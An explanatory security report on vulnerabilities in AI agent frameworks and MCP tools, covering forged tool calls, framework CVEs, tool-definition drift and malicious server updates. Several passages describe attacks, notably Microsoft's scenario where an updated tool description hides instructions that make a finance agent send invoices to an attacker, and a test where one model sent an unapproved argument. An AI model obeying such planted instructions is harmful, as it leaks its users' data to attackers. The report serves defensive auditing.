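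An attacker must first be able to insert events into the session history. How hard that is depends on the application built around ADK, and the score of 9.3 is based on the assumption that it takes no special privileges. OSV lists every release before the fix as affected, as far back as 0.1.0, because its entry has no known starting version for the flaw. That range is probably too broad, at least for the forged approvals, because the confirmation step did not exist before 1.14.0.

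The flaw also weakens old approval records as evidence. A bank might keep them to show that an employee authorised each transfer. Before version 2.5.0, ADK did not make sure that the call it ran was the one the employee had seen, so the bank would need other records to show that the two matched.

### What a framework has to check before it runs a call

The table separates the two failures. The severity scores for Google and Vercel use version 4.0 of the scoring system and the others use version 3.1, so ranking them by score is unreliable.

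| Product | Could a call reach a tool outside the permitted set? | Could a tool run without a model's request? | What the attacker needed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring AI | Yes | No | Influence over the model and the tool's name | 6.5 (NIST: 9.8) |
| mcp-server-kubernetes | Yes | The server cannot tell | Access to the server | 8.8 |
| Google ADK | Yes | Yes | A way to add events to the session history | 9.3 |
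| AgentCore harness | No | Yes | A login | 8.1 |
| Vercel's Codex and OpenCode packages | No | Yes | Code running in the sandbox on Linux | 6.3 each |

trackr.live attributes all four CoreBreak CVEs to one missing check, namely that a model had authorised the call. That describes the AWS and Vercel flaws well, but it leaves out ADK's failure to check whether the tool belonged to the agent. The official categories do not separate the failures either. NVD's *CVE-2026-59318 Detail* (2026) puts the Spring AI flaw under "Incorrect Authorization", the same category as the Vercel flaws.

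The check on the permitted set is simple. In the file assistant, the framework could use one collection of tools both to generate the definitions for a request and to look up the calls that come back:

```python
def run_call(call, offered):
    tool = offered.get(call.name)
    if tool is None:
        raise ValueError("That tool is not available for this request")
    return tool(**call.arguments)
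```

Here `offered` contains only the tools whose definitions the framework sent with the current request. A call to `delete_file` now fails because the function looks up names only in `offered`. The same rule would have prevented the Spring AI flaw, but not the AWS flaw, where the caller named a tool that the harness was supposed to have.

To stop that kind of call, the framework has to check whether the model requested it. When Vercel's repaired relay detects a request from the model, it issues a short-lived, single-use authorisation for that tool and that exact input, so code in the sandbox cannot use it for anything else. This would not have helped Spring AI, because the model had requested the forbidden tool. Neither check can detect that a model is following injected instructions when it requests a tool it is allowed to use.

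An organisation can use a gateway between its agents and their tools to check each call against the permitted set. A sample project from AWS does this, and its gateway refuses calls to unregistered tools. Commands that the agent runs directly in a shell do not pass through the gateway, so the project restricts them with a sandbox and a list of permitted commands.

Logs can show whether tools have run without a model's request, if they record model replies and tool calls in order. trackr.live recommends looking for any tool call that has no model reply before it in the same turn. The order matters because the model usually replies again after a tool has run, and that later reply could make a forged call look normal. The search also has to use the framework's own names for log entries, because a search with the wrong names finds nothing, which looks the same as a clean result. trackr.live suggests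 first trying the search on a log known to contain a genuine tool call.

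## What does the wider record of framework vulnerabilities show?

Many published vulnerabilities in agent frameworks lie in the software around the tools, such as the code that saves an agent's memory, opens documents or accepts connections from the network. Unlike most of the flaws described so far, they don't change which tools a model can call or let someone run a tool without the model, so an auditor could list every tool correctly and still not find them.

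Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented a batch of these flaws at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026. Straiker lists their talk under a title that begins "No tools required". *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026), an essay that draws on The Register's report of the talk, counts eleven vulnerabilities in six frameworks: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's ADK. In Claroty's podcast interview *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal gives larger totals of 21 findings and 12 CVEs, but these include Cloudflare's software for running agent-written code.

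### Saved memory and ordinary documents

LangGraph, from the makers of LangChain, is a framework for multi-step agents. Its checkpointer saves the agent's state after each step so the agent can resume later. Check Point found that an attacker could use the checkpointer to take over the server.

An application may let users filter their agent's history, for example to show only the steps that belong to one user. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, explains that the SQLite checkpointer handled the filter's value safely but inserted the field name directly into its SQL query. An attacker who chose the field name could therefore rewrite the query to return a saved step that had never been in the database (CVE-2025-67644).

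That alone would only have misled the application. But LangGraph then turned the returned record back into live Python objects (deserialisation), and the storage format let a record specify a Python function for LangGraph to run while loading the record (CVE-2026-28277). An attacker could therefore use a false record to run commands on the server. The attack doesn't involve the model and works even if the agent has no tools.

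The attack works only if the application exposes the history search to users, lets them control the filter, and uses the vulnerable storage. LangChain's hosted service runs on a different database, PostgreSQL, and was not vulnerable. The checkpointer for Redis, another database, had the same kind of injection flaw (CVE-2026-27022). Check Point's summary lists Redis as a route to the full attack, but Porat's technical account demonstrates that attack only with SQLite.

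Porat reported all three flaws on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQLite flaw three weeks later, which was enough to break the chain. It fixed the deserialisation flaw on 5 March 2026. Porat's summary lists that fix under langgraph 1.0.10, but his timeline lists it under langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1, a separate package, so a team should check both.

LangChain's storage code had a related flaw, CVE-2025-68664. The library uses a reserved key to mark the objects it saves, but it did not escape that key in ordinary data. An attacker's data could therefore be loaded from storage as a LangChain object, which could expose passwords or API keys in the server's environment. Cyera's *LangDrained* groups this flaw with two others, which exposed files on the server and conversations in the checkpoint database.

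CrewAI's flaw was in its PDF text extraction, which few people would think to examine. Its developers used an existing library for this. Tal doubts they realised that the library's function for getting text also processes the file's images, fonts and compressed data, using code that had contained a vulnerability since 2005. The tool's reachable effects therefore included whatever a malicious PDF could do to the parser, even though a tool that reads PDFs looks harmless in an inventory.

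### Langflow, which attackers are using

There is no public evidence of an attack for most of the flaws above, but attackers have exploited vulnerabilities in Langflow, an open-source, IBM-owned platform for building agents with little code. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) lists twelve as of 11 August, only one of which was on record before 2026. Its authors work for VulnCheck, which tracks exploitation. Six of the twelve were also in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

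VulnCheck put deliberately vulnerable copies of Langflow on the internet to see what attackers would do. It recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three of the flaws in these decoys. The figure shows how actively attackers are searching, not how many organisations they have broken into. VulnCheck also found hundreds of real Langflow servers that were still vulnerable.

Reiter and colleagues followed two of the intruders. One exploited an unchecked file name in an upload feature, installed remote-access software and ran a program that collected passwords and keys. The other exploited a missing login check, used the server to mine cryptocurrency, turned off its audit log and began scanning for more targets. Neither attack they describe required the intruder to deceive a model.

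The security company Sysdig saw attempts to exploit CVE-2026-33017 about 20 hours after the advisory appeared, according to VPNCentral's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours*. That flaw let anyone run code through Langflow's public endpoint for building workflows. The security firm Tenable reported the upload flaw, CVE-2026-5027, in January, and The Stack (2026) writes that Langflow's maintainers took months to acknowledge it and release a fix.

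IBM has since disclosed further groups of flaws. Its *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* covers weaknesses in how Langflow connects to MCP servers. One of them, CVE-2026-9077, changes what a model can call. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* describes it as a way around a restriction that should have let only the local machine configure MCP servers. Someone who can add a server to the configuration can offer an agent tools that its developer never chose.

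The other two groups of vulnerabilities are in the framework around the tools. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* describes ways for logged-in users to bypass the checks on custom Python components, much as Microsoft's researchers bypassed Semantic Kernel's validator. IBM's *Langflow is affected by weaknesses in secret handling and sensitive configuration access* reports, among other weaknesses, that Langflow generated encryption keys from short secrets with a random-number module not meant for cryptography.

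Upgrading to fix one flaw can leave another in place. Field Effect, a security company, lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as vulnerable to CVE-2026-9198, which attackers were already exploiting in August. A team that moved to 1.10.3 would have avoided that flaw but still had CVE-2026-9196, one of the flaws in custom components.

### One flaw in five organisations' servers

A vulnerability can also be in the code of the tool itself, as it was in Semantic Kernel's hotel search.

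In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Stanciuc (October 2026) reported one such mistake at Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. In each case, an MCP server took an address from an agent and sent a request to it without checking where the address led. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, matters because the server can often reach internal systems that an outsider cannot, so whoever steers the agent can reach those systems through the server.

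Google's flaw, CVE-2026-14540, was in its MCP Toolbox for Databases and has a severity score of 8.0. The fix lets operators allow or block ranges of addresses and guards against addresses whose destination changes after the check. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documentation. One checked each address against a list of approved sites, while the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan introduced the flaw when it adapted the server from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

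Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who reported all five, had argued in May that the problem was structural. If so, he predicted, teams with no shared code would make the same mistake. The five reports fit the prediction, although most of the details outside Google's advisory come from him. The reports can't show how common the mistake is, because he was looking for it.

The table lists the main flaws with a CVE number. "Unknown" means that there is no clear public statement either way.

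| Product and CVE | Cause | Effect | Fixed version | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph with SQLite, CVE-2025-67644 | Field name pasted into a database query | False records from the agent's memory | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 | Unknown |
| LangGraph, CVE-2026-28277 | Saved data could name a function to run | Code execution on the server | langgraph 1.0.10 | None known |
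| LangGraph with Redis, CVE-2026-27022 | Field name pasted into a database query | Altered query | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 | Unknown |
| LangChain, CVE-2025-68664 | Ordinary data mistaken for a saved object | Exposure of secrets | langchain-core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 | Unknown |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Public endpoint ran code without a login | Code execution on the server | 1.9.0 | Yes, from March 2026 |
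| Langflow, CVE-2026-5027 | Unchecked file name in an upload | Files written anywhere on the server | 1.9.0 | Yes, from May 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-9198 | Login bypass combined with a code flaw | Server takeover | Later than 1.10.0 | Yes, by August 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-9077 | Way around a local-only restriction | New MCP servers in the configuration | 1.11.0 | Unknown |
| Google MCP Toolbox, CVE-2026-14540 | No check on where an address led | Requests to internal systems | Later than 1.4.0 | Unknown |

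Of these nine, only CVE-2026-9077 can add to the tools a model may call.

### What two larger counts found

A table of well-known cases is little help in estimating how often a language model is a necessary part of an attack. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They collected 2,888 vulnerabilities from three public databases, all in the 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software. Five researchers then worked out how an attacker's input would reach the vulnerable code in each case.

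The researchers classed 2,772 of the 2,888 records as unrelated to language models, even though all came from AI components. Of the remaining 116, only 41 needed a model somewhere in the attack. In 20 of those, a program ran code or an expression that the model had written, and in seven it ran a database query written by the model. Another seven were classed as agent or tool actions, where the model chooses a tool or fills in its arguments. In the last seven, a program displayed or interpreted the model's output unsafely.

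Seven in 2,888 is about one in 400, but the components include general machine-learning libraries that have no tools at all, which makes the share look smaller. It is safer to compare the seven with the 41 cases that needed a model, of which they make up about a sixth. The researchers left doubtful cases out of the 41, and their records end in 2025, before Spring AI, Google and AWS published the dispatch flaws described earlier.

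The 41 flaws were unusually serious. Databases rate 51.2% of them critical, a larger share than among the 75 other AI-related flaws or in the collections of conventional flaws the researchers used for comparison. The size of the difference is less certain because the paper's abstract and main text give different figures.

In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) looked for new flaws instead of counting published ones. Their program, also called ToFu, reads a tool's definition and uses a language model to help choose from 74 security checks. For instance, if the definition describes an argument as a path inside a workspace, the tool should not open files outside that workspace. ToFu then calls the tool for 60 seconds with arguments that fit the schema but violate the expected limits. Where possible, ToFu monitors the files the tool opens and the connections it makes. Otherwise,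 it treats a normal reply to a hostile argument as a sign that the tool accepted the argument.

The researchers started from a catalogue of 13,875 MCP servers. After they removed duplicates, unpopular projects and projects in languages ToFu does not support, 1,404 projects with recognisable tools remained, and 273 of those ran well enough to test. ToFu reported 508 possible bugs. The researchers rejected 103 on review and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs affecting 343 tools on 118 servers.

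So 43% of the servers that ran had at least one bug. That is a high rate, but many of the bugs are mild:

| Type of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Returning hostile text that a web page might run as code | 115 |
| Reaching files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Letting the caller forge lines in a log | 58 |
| Sending requests to forbidden addresses | 7 |
| Leaking data | 5 |
| Running operating-system commands | 3 |
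| Leaving a temporary file behind | 1 |

The bugs involving web text and logs make up two thirds of the total, and they do harm only if another program displays the text or someone relies on the log. The seven request flaws also give Mohiuddin's argument only modest support. But the test left out many servers because they needed a password or an outside service. Servers that connect to a company's mail or customer records are probably among them, and a bug in one of those could do far more damage.

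ToFu tests whether a tool is safe when it receives a hostile argument, but does not test whether an attacker could get a model to send one. Ananto and colleagues also assume that the framework advertises tools faithfully and passes calls to the right code, so their count excludes stray annotations and dispatch flaws.

### Familiar bugs and unusual access

One could argue that little in this record is new. Tal himself calls most of Check Point's findings classic bugs that programmers have known how to handle for 20 years, and says that most were simple to fix, often by adding a missing check. He tells security teams that "everything that was correct yesterday is correct today", so they should install updates, grant few permissions and not depend on any one defence. The attacks on Langflow support this view, since the intruders wanted passwords and computing power, which they could have sought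 on any badly protected server.

Check Point's written account focuses more on what an agent can reach. A compromised LangGraph server can expose the keys for paid AI services, every past conversation, customer records and a route into the internal network. Such access makes a breach more damaging, but it doesn't make the framework a new kind of target, since an SQL injection flaw in a payroll server would also be disastrous. Check Point also sells security products for agents and promotes them in the same article.

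The difference lies more in how an attacker gets in. Tal points out that someone attacking an ordinary server often had to find an open port or a programming interface. An agent takes in text and files from strangers as part of its normal work. If the framework mishandles that material, the developer cannot prevent the attack by removing dangerous tools. Tal overstates this when he says that a framework flaw affects every agent with no preconditions, since the LangGraph chain had several. The CrewAI case supports his claim better, because reading a PDF is a normal task for an agent.

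If this is right, an audit has to cover the framework and its version, the database that holds the agent's memory, and the libraries that open its files, as well as the tools. Companies already keep such inventories for other software. Cyera, which sells products for tracking sensitive data, believes most organisations do not know that they use LangChain.

Ordinary practice may also work less well for repairs. Ma and colleagues asked five automated repair agents, each with four models, to patch the flaws in their collection. The success rate averaged 10.8% lower than for conventional vulnerabilities. Of the 20 combinations, 16 fixed nothing in at least one of three categories, one of which was agent and tool actions. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. The categories are small, however, and the models, such as GPT-5.2-Codex,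 are no longer the strongest. The experiment also did not measure how well human maintainers would have done.

### What a count of CVEs leaves out

A CVE records something that a vendor or researcher considers a flaw. Langflow lets developers publish a project as a shared playground that strangers can use without an account, which Reiter and colleagues think makes exposure to the internet more likely. This feature has no CVE of its own because it works as designed. For the same reason, there is no separate CVE for a tool that runs any Python code it receives, or for the Strands Agents behaviour that resumes a tool call from the message history.

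Private software is also mostly missing from the record. AWS published a CVE for its hosted harness, but a company that fixes an agent built for its own staff has no outside users to warn.

Vendors also differ in which vulnerabilities they assign CVEs to. According to *The Runtime Is the Bug*, two of the Black Hat findings had no CVE at the time of the talk. In Microsoft Agent Framework, one user could plant data in a saved session, and the data would run as code when another user rewound the session. Microsoft strengthened the framework and paid a $10,000 bounty, but issued no CVE because the product was not yet generally available. In Google's ADK, a component for developers could write files that later ran as Python. Google at first disputed the report, then made changes and paid $3,133.70.

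Cloudflare's handling of its flaws may cause more trouble for users. Tal says his team broke the separation between customers whose code ran on the same machine, and that Cloudflare confirmed two critical flaws and paid for them. Cloudflare then published neither a CVE nor an advisory, citing project policy. People can also run the affected software themselves. A vulnerability scanner would not warn anyone who had pinned their installation to the January version, and Tal found no mention of the flaws in the release notes.

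Counts of exploited flaws vary by source and date. In June The Stack called CVE-2026-5027 the third Langflow flaw that attackers had exploited in 2026, but VulnCheck lists it as the fifth. VulnCheck dates its entry to 8 June, the day its staff investigated the decoy, although the intruder first opened a session there on 20 May. SecurityWeek later reported attacks using CVE-2026-0768, which is not among the twelve flaws on VulnCheck's list.

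Finally, the flaws people find depend on where they look and which tools they use. Huntr's bounties draw researchers to the 230 components in Ma and colleagues' study, and Porat notes that several teams were examining LangGraph in late 2025 and independently found two of the same flaws. Ananto and colleagues ran five other analysers on the 273 servers they had tested with ToFu, and the results varied widely. Cisco's scanner flagged 46 servers, the code analyser CodeQL flagged 95, and a review by the language model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119. These tools look for different things, and the researchers did not check all of the tools' findings by hand. ToFu flagged 118 servers, almost the same number as Claude, but only 71 servers were flagged by both.

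## How do tools change after someone has approved them?

A scan like ToFu's describes a server as it was on the day of the test, and a person's approval has the same limit. A tool that someone approved in March may have a new description by May, or it may have the same description but run new code. Drift is any change in a tool's definition, code or behaviour that its users have not reviewed. Most drift is ordinary maintenance, but when a server gains its users' trust and then turns malicious, security researchers call it a "rug pull".

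### How a client learns of a change

Under the current revision of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, a client still gets its list of tools by sending a `tools/list` request. The revision adds two required fields to the server's reply (Model Context Protocol, 2026). `ttlMs` is the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the list as fresh, and the specification's sample reply sets it to 300,000, or five minutes. `cacheScope` controls whether a shared gateway may give its stored copy to other users.

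During that time the client can keep using its copy of the list. Afterwards it should fetch a new copy when it next needs the list. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the two fields describes the time as an estimate, because a server may change its tools sooner.

A server can also announce changes. The client opens a long-lived connection with a `subscriptions/listen` request and asks for notices about tools. A server that supports notices should then send one whenever its tool list changes. The notice doesn't include the change itself, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one.

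Servers don't have to offer notices, and clients don't have to subscribe to them. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, users report that the editor does not act on these notices during a session. They say, for example, that tools a server adds after login don't appear until the user restarts the session.

A server that turns malicious can delay discovery by setting a long freshness time for its tool list. In the personal project *hardened-mcp-server*, the developer jkelly-dev1 simulated a server that changed a tool after the client had approved it. The client checked its copy of the list twelve times, 30 seconds apart. When it accepted the server's freshness time of five minutes, nine of the twelve checks came after the change but before the client noticed it. When the client capped the freshness time at 60 seconds, only one did. When it fetched the list at every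 check, none did, but this required an extra request each time.

The protocol's designers consider this risk minimal because a client can ignore the server's cache time, but that protects only clients whose developers thought to do so. The protocol's Python library limits the cache time to 24 hours, which still allows many calls. Honest servers are less of a concern because Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* sets the default to zero, so a list is out of date as soon as it arrives.

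An auditor who saves a copy of a long tool list should refetch all its pages from the beginning, because each page expires separately and a change between two requests can leave duplicates or gaps in the copy.

### What the specification asks about approval

Most of the specification's advice on approval is about individual calls. Applications should make clear which tools the model has, show when one runs, and ask the user to confirm operations. Clients should also show the user the inputs before sending them to the server. But the rules for tools do not require a client to ask for approval again when a tool's definition changes, so each client's developers decide whether it will.

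The rule for installation is stricter. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires a client that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command it will run, in full, and wait for the user's explicit approval. The rule covers only new installations, and servers already installed continue to work as before.

Suppose the file assistant's tools now come from an MCP server that another company maintains. After the developer approves the server, four things could change that the approval may not cover.

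| What changes | Example | Would a fresh tool list show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The definition | The description of `read_file` gets new wording | Yes |
| The code behind the definition | `load_text` starts sending a copy of every file to someone else | No |
| The configuration that tells the client which servers to use | A different program starts under the old server's name | Only if its definitions differ |
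| A library or remote service that the tool relies on | A library update rewords the error messages | Usually not |

Change notices have the same blind spots, because a server sends them only when its list changes.

### A new definition from the same server

In June 2026, Microsoft's incident response team described how an attacker could use a changed tool description to steal a company's financial data. The team presented this as a general attack pattern and did not name a victim.

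A finance team builds an agent to help analysts with supplier invoices. The agent can look up approved suppliers, read correspondence in Outlook, and call another company's MCP server to check bank details. The head of the service approves that server, but nobody separately reviews its security.

Later, a developer of the bank-details server publishes an update. The tool's name and the summary users see stay the same, but the description the model reads has changed. It now contains hidden instructions to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the agent's next request, supposedly to help detect fraud. If the company's settings don't require a new approval when a description changes, the instructions take effect without review.

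An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices and sends them to the server with the request. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the summary to the attacker. Every step is within the agent's permissions because the analyst is allowed to see the invoices and the company has approved the server. An alert for forbidden actions may therefore never fire.

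Microsoft recommends scrutinizing changes to a tool's description as closely as changes to the agent's own instructions. It also advises companies to keep a list of approved publishers and servers, name an owner for every outside server, and switch on only the tools an agent needs. The last measure would stop a server from quietly adding a tool, but not this attack, because the altered tool was already switched on.

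Two of Microsoft's other recommendations could still protect the company after the new description took effect. A filter on outgoing data could block the invoices, and an approval step for sharing financial data could let a person refuse the call, if they saw what the agent was about to send. Microsoft sells products for most of these measures, but the advice to review changed descriptions doesn't depend on those products.

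An update can also change parts of a tool's definition that a reviewer doesn't normally see. Besides the description, an MCP tool can have a display title, hints about its behaviour, and a marker that copies an argument into a header of the web request. If an update adds that marker to an argument that holds a password, every proxy between the client and the server can read the password in the header, even though the description and the model's behaviour haven't changed.

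Many such changes may have no effect on the model. jkelly-dev1 tried five altered definitions on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, with six trials of each. A false title did not lead either model to the wrong tool, and an added instruction to skip confirmation prompts did not change which tool they called. The models differed when the altered definition accepted extra arguments and included one with an outside web address as its default value. Claude refused all six times. GPT called the tool all six times, leaving the address alone but sending an argument that was not in the approved definition. With one task per change and six trials, these results are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on the model to reject a bad update.

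### New code behind the same definition

Companies use Postmark to send email from their applications. In September 2025 Koi Security reported that someone had copied the code of Postmark's official MCP server and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked properly, and developers recommended the package to colleagues.

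Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the author's server. The Hacker News (2025) describes the package as the first malicious MCP server that researchers had found in real use. The copied messages could include password-reset links, invoices and customer data.

The new line only changed how the tool sent a message, so the model would have seen the same definition as before. The email still reached the right person, so the user would have had no reason to suspect anything. Asking the user to confirm each email would not have helped much either, since the server added the extra recipient after the user approved the message.

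The package had more than 1,643 downloads before its removal, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. That is not a count of victims, because one developer can download a package several times and some downloads may have been of earlier versions. The author deleted the package from npm, but that does not remove copies already installed.

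OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public record that lets scanners recognise the package, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. A team that always installed the newest version could have been sending copies of its email throughout that time. Staying on version 1.0.15 would have avoided the line of code that copied the email, but the team would still have been trusting a package that imitated Postmark's.

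### A different program under an approved name

Programmers often share a project's settings along with its code, and in Cursor those settings can include MCP servers. Each server's entry has a name and the command that starts the server on the programmer's machine. Cursor prompted the programmer to approve each new entry.

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed that Cursor tied this approval only to the entry's name. Anyone who could edit the shared project could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with a different one. Cursor then ran the new command without asking every time the colleague opened the project. The Check Point researchers named the flaw MCPoison.

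The command ran with the programmer's permissions when the project opened. The attacker could therefore reach source code and passwords for cloud services without influencing a model, even if no agent called a tool.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. Cursor now asks for approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space. Tenable gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 and reports that nobody had exploited it before its disclosure. Intruder's *CVE-2025-54136* lists a score of 8.8 and quotes a social media post that credits Check Point with finding that configuration files could also run commands in Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

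Cursor's new prompt covers changes to the entry in the settings, but not to the program that the entry starts. If the command is "start postmark-mcp" and the package changes, the entry stays the same, so the prompt doesn't appear.

Configuration can also bring in a server that nobody has approved at all, as the Langflow flaw CVE-2026-9077 allowed.

Public registries have a similar weakness, since an entry can keep its name while the server behind it moves. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found 370 servers in the official MCP registry whose entries had changed to point to a different host. Kraishan believes most of these were routine moves. But the registry cannot distinguish a company that changed its hosting provider from an attacker who took over its entry, and the protocol does not alert clients already using the server.

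### A changed library or remote service

A tool can also change even if its code and settings stay the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers for eleven weeks. They chose reputable servers that needed no password, used only tools that read data, and recorded each server's exact version.

The researchers first sent each tool a set of test inputs three times to learn how much its answers normally varied. They then sent the same inputs on eleven later occasions, the last after 77 days. They counted a tool as changed only if its answers differed from the original ones by more than its normal variation could explain. Seven of the 59 tools had changed, although every server still had the same version number.

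The causes were different:

| Tools | What changed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | New weather data |
| One tool that recommends AWS documentation | Its recommendations, which had nothing in common with the original ones by day 55 | Probably the AWS service behind it |
| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | The wording of error messages | A library that probably changed when the researchers reinstalled the servers |

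The weather tools were working correctly. A forecast tool that gave the same answer for eleven weeks would be broken.

The AWS tool passes each request to a service that Amazon runs, so Amazon can change the results without anyone updating the MCP server. The researchers did not find out what had changed in that service. Two other tools on the same server returned consistent answers throughout, so a fault in the whole server is unlikely.

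Chen and colleagues conclude from the reinstalled servers that pinning a server's version does not pin its behavior. A server's developers write only part of its code and take the rest from libraries. These servers used a library that checks inputs, and their shared toolkit accepted any release of it within two major versions. When the researchers reinstalled the servers, the installer picked a release, and the error messages changed. The researchers had not recorded which release they had before, so they can't say exactly what the installer replaced.

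A team can prevent this problem with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every library a program uses. It doesn't cover remote services. As jkelly-dev1 points out, it also doesn't help when a tool's definition refers to a list of permitted arguments stored at a web address. Whoever controls that address can change what the tool accepts without altering the definition.

None of the seven changes was evidence of an attack. Three other tools also gave different results, but the researchers left them out because the test setup had caused the differences. In one case, someone had renamed a folder on the researchers' own machine, and the file server correctly reported the new location. An organisation that repeats such tests should expect similar false alarms.

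The other 52 tools may have changed without the test detecting it. Ten of the tools that seemed completely stable returned an error for every test input, so the test showed only that the error stayed the same. It would also have missed a change like the one in postmark-mcp, which affected who received the email but not what the tool returned. And because the test covered only 16 servers, chosen for their good reputation, it can't show how often tools change across the thousands of servers available, which anyone can publish.

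### How often tools change

Two studies of the official registry seem to disagree about how often entries change. Kraishan found that 51.1% of servers with more than one published version had changed their description, software packages or web address. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that about three quarters of entries did not change over 89 days.

Kraishan and Bharti differ mainly in which servers they counted. Kraishan's percentage leaves out the many servers that have published only one version. The 4,547 servers that changed are 21% of all 21,643 in the registry, which is close to Bharti's one quarter.

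Changes are also concentrated in a few projects. In Bharti's data, 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes. Extrapolating from the daily rate of change therefore overestimates how fast an audit goes out of date. On a typical day 1.47% of entries changed. If each day's changes had fallen on entries at random, 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 36%, would have changed after 30 days. The measured figure was 11.9%, because the same servers kept changing. Only 3.3% of entries had a new description after 30 days.

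Kraishan calls 40.6% of the servers with several versions "silent" changers because their description or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same. The label covers even harmless edits, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a description. At least half of the servers that changed at all did so on the day they first appeared, as one would expect if developers were tidying up new entries.

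Servers that changed silently had almost three times the odds of a serious security warning from Kraishan's scanner. Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance could explain both the changes and the warnings. Only 56% of the warnings in a hand-checked sample were correct. The scanner found none of the hidden instructions used in published attacks in the 14,353 servers whose code it examined, although it could have missed disguised ones.

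Neither study could measure how the tools themselves changed, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers and compared the tools in each server's first version with those in its latest. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped or replaced another 22.1%. In the published packages, the most common changes were new descriptions and additional tools.

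Even well-meant changes can make an agent less reliable. Liu and colleagues used a language model to update 123 servers in ways that imitated real maintenance, and tested agents on the same tasks before and after the updates. Performance fell by 13.7% with GPT-5.4 and by 14.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, though newer models have since overtaken both. Added and modified tools caused most of the drop, while removing tools that a task didn't need made almost no difference.

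### Deciding what to review again

Rechecking only the servers that have changed most often can miss most later changes. When Bharti ranked servers by their past changes, the top 5% included only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed in the following period. Few servers had any history of changing their descriptions, and about half of the changes were on servers too new to have a history.

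Bharti instead recommends checking a description whenever it differs from the stored copy, and going through the whole list from time to time. This is a lot of work for the registry's operator, since the registry saw almost 39 description changes a day. But a company with 50 servers would have only one to review roughly every ten days, at the registry's average rate of about two changes per 1,000 servers per day. Changes to the tool definitions themselves would add to that.

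Refusing all updates would avoid the work but leave known flaws in place. A team that froze Semantic Kernel at .NET version 1.70.0 to prevent drift would have kept the exposed download function. An update also fixed MCPoison.

A long review has the same drawback, because the old version stays in use until the review ends. Reviewers can shorten it by comparing the old and new tool lists and starting with whatever the update adds or rewrites. Removed tools can wait, since their absence may break a task but gives an attacker nothing new to call. The comparison won't reveal a change like the one in postmark-mcp, so for a tool that sends email or moves money, someone also has to read the new code.

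## Do tools do what their descriptions say?

A company that reviews every change to a tool's definition can still approve a definition that was wrong from the start. The model cannot correct the mistake, because it chooses tools by their definitions and never sees the code. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) calls this an information asymmetry. MCP has no built-in way to check that a tool's definition matches its code.

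The file assistant's `read_file` had this fault from the beginning because its description mentioned only the project folder. A reviewer who trusted that description would conclude that the tool could not read a private key stored elsewhere on the disk.

### Hints that a server gives about its own tools

MCP tool annotations, the four hints about a tool's behaviour, are also a server's own claims. If a server leaves them out, clients should assume the riskier behaviour, for instance that the tool may destroy data. An honest server therefore uses the hints mostly to mark a tool as safer than clients would otherwise assume, which a dishonest server would also want to do.

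The protocol's developers saw this problem when they first discussed the hints. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust, and Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The resulting specification was a compromise, according to Model Context Protocol. Every annotation is a hint, clients must distrust hints from untrusted servers, and each client decides how much weight to give the rest. The documentation for the C# library, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, warns that even a tool's display title may misdescribe the tool.

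Hints are more useful when one company runs both the server and the client. The company could let tools marked read-only run freely and require confirmation for those marked destructive. In practice, most clients treat installing a server as a sign of trust and don't distinguish between its tools.

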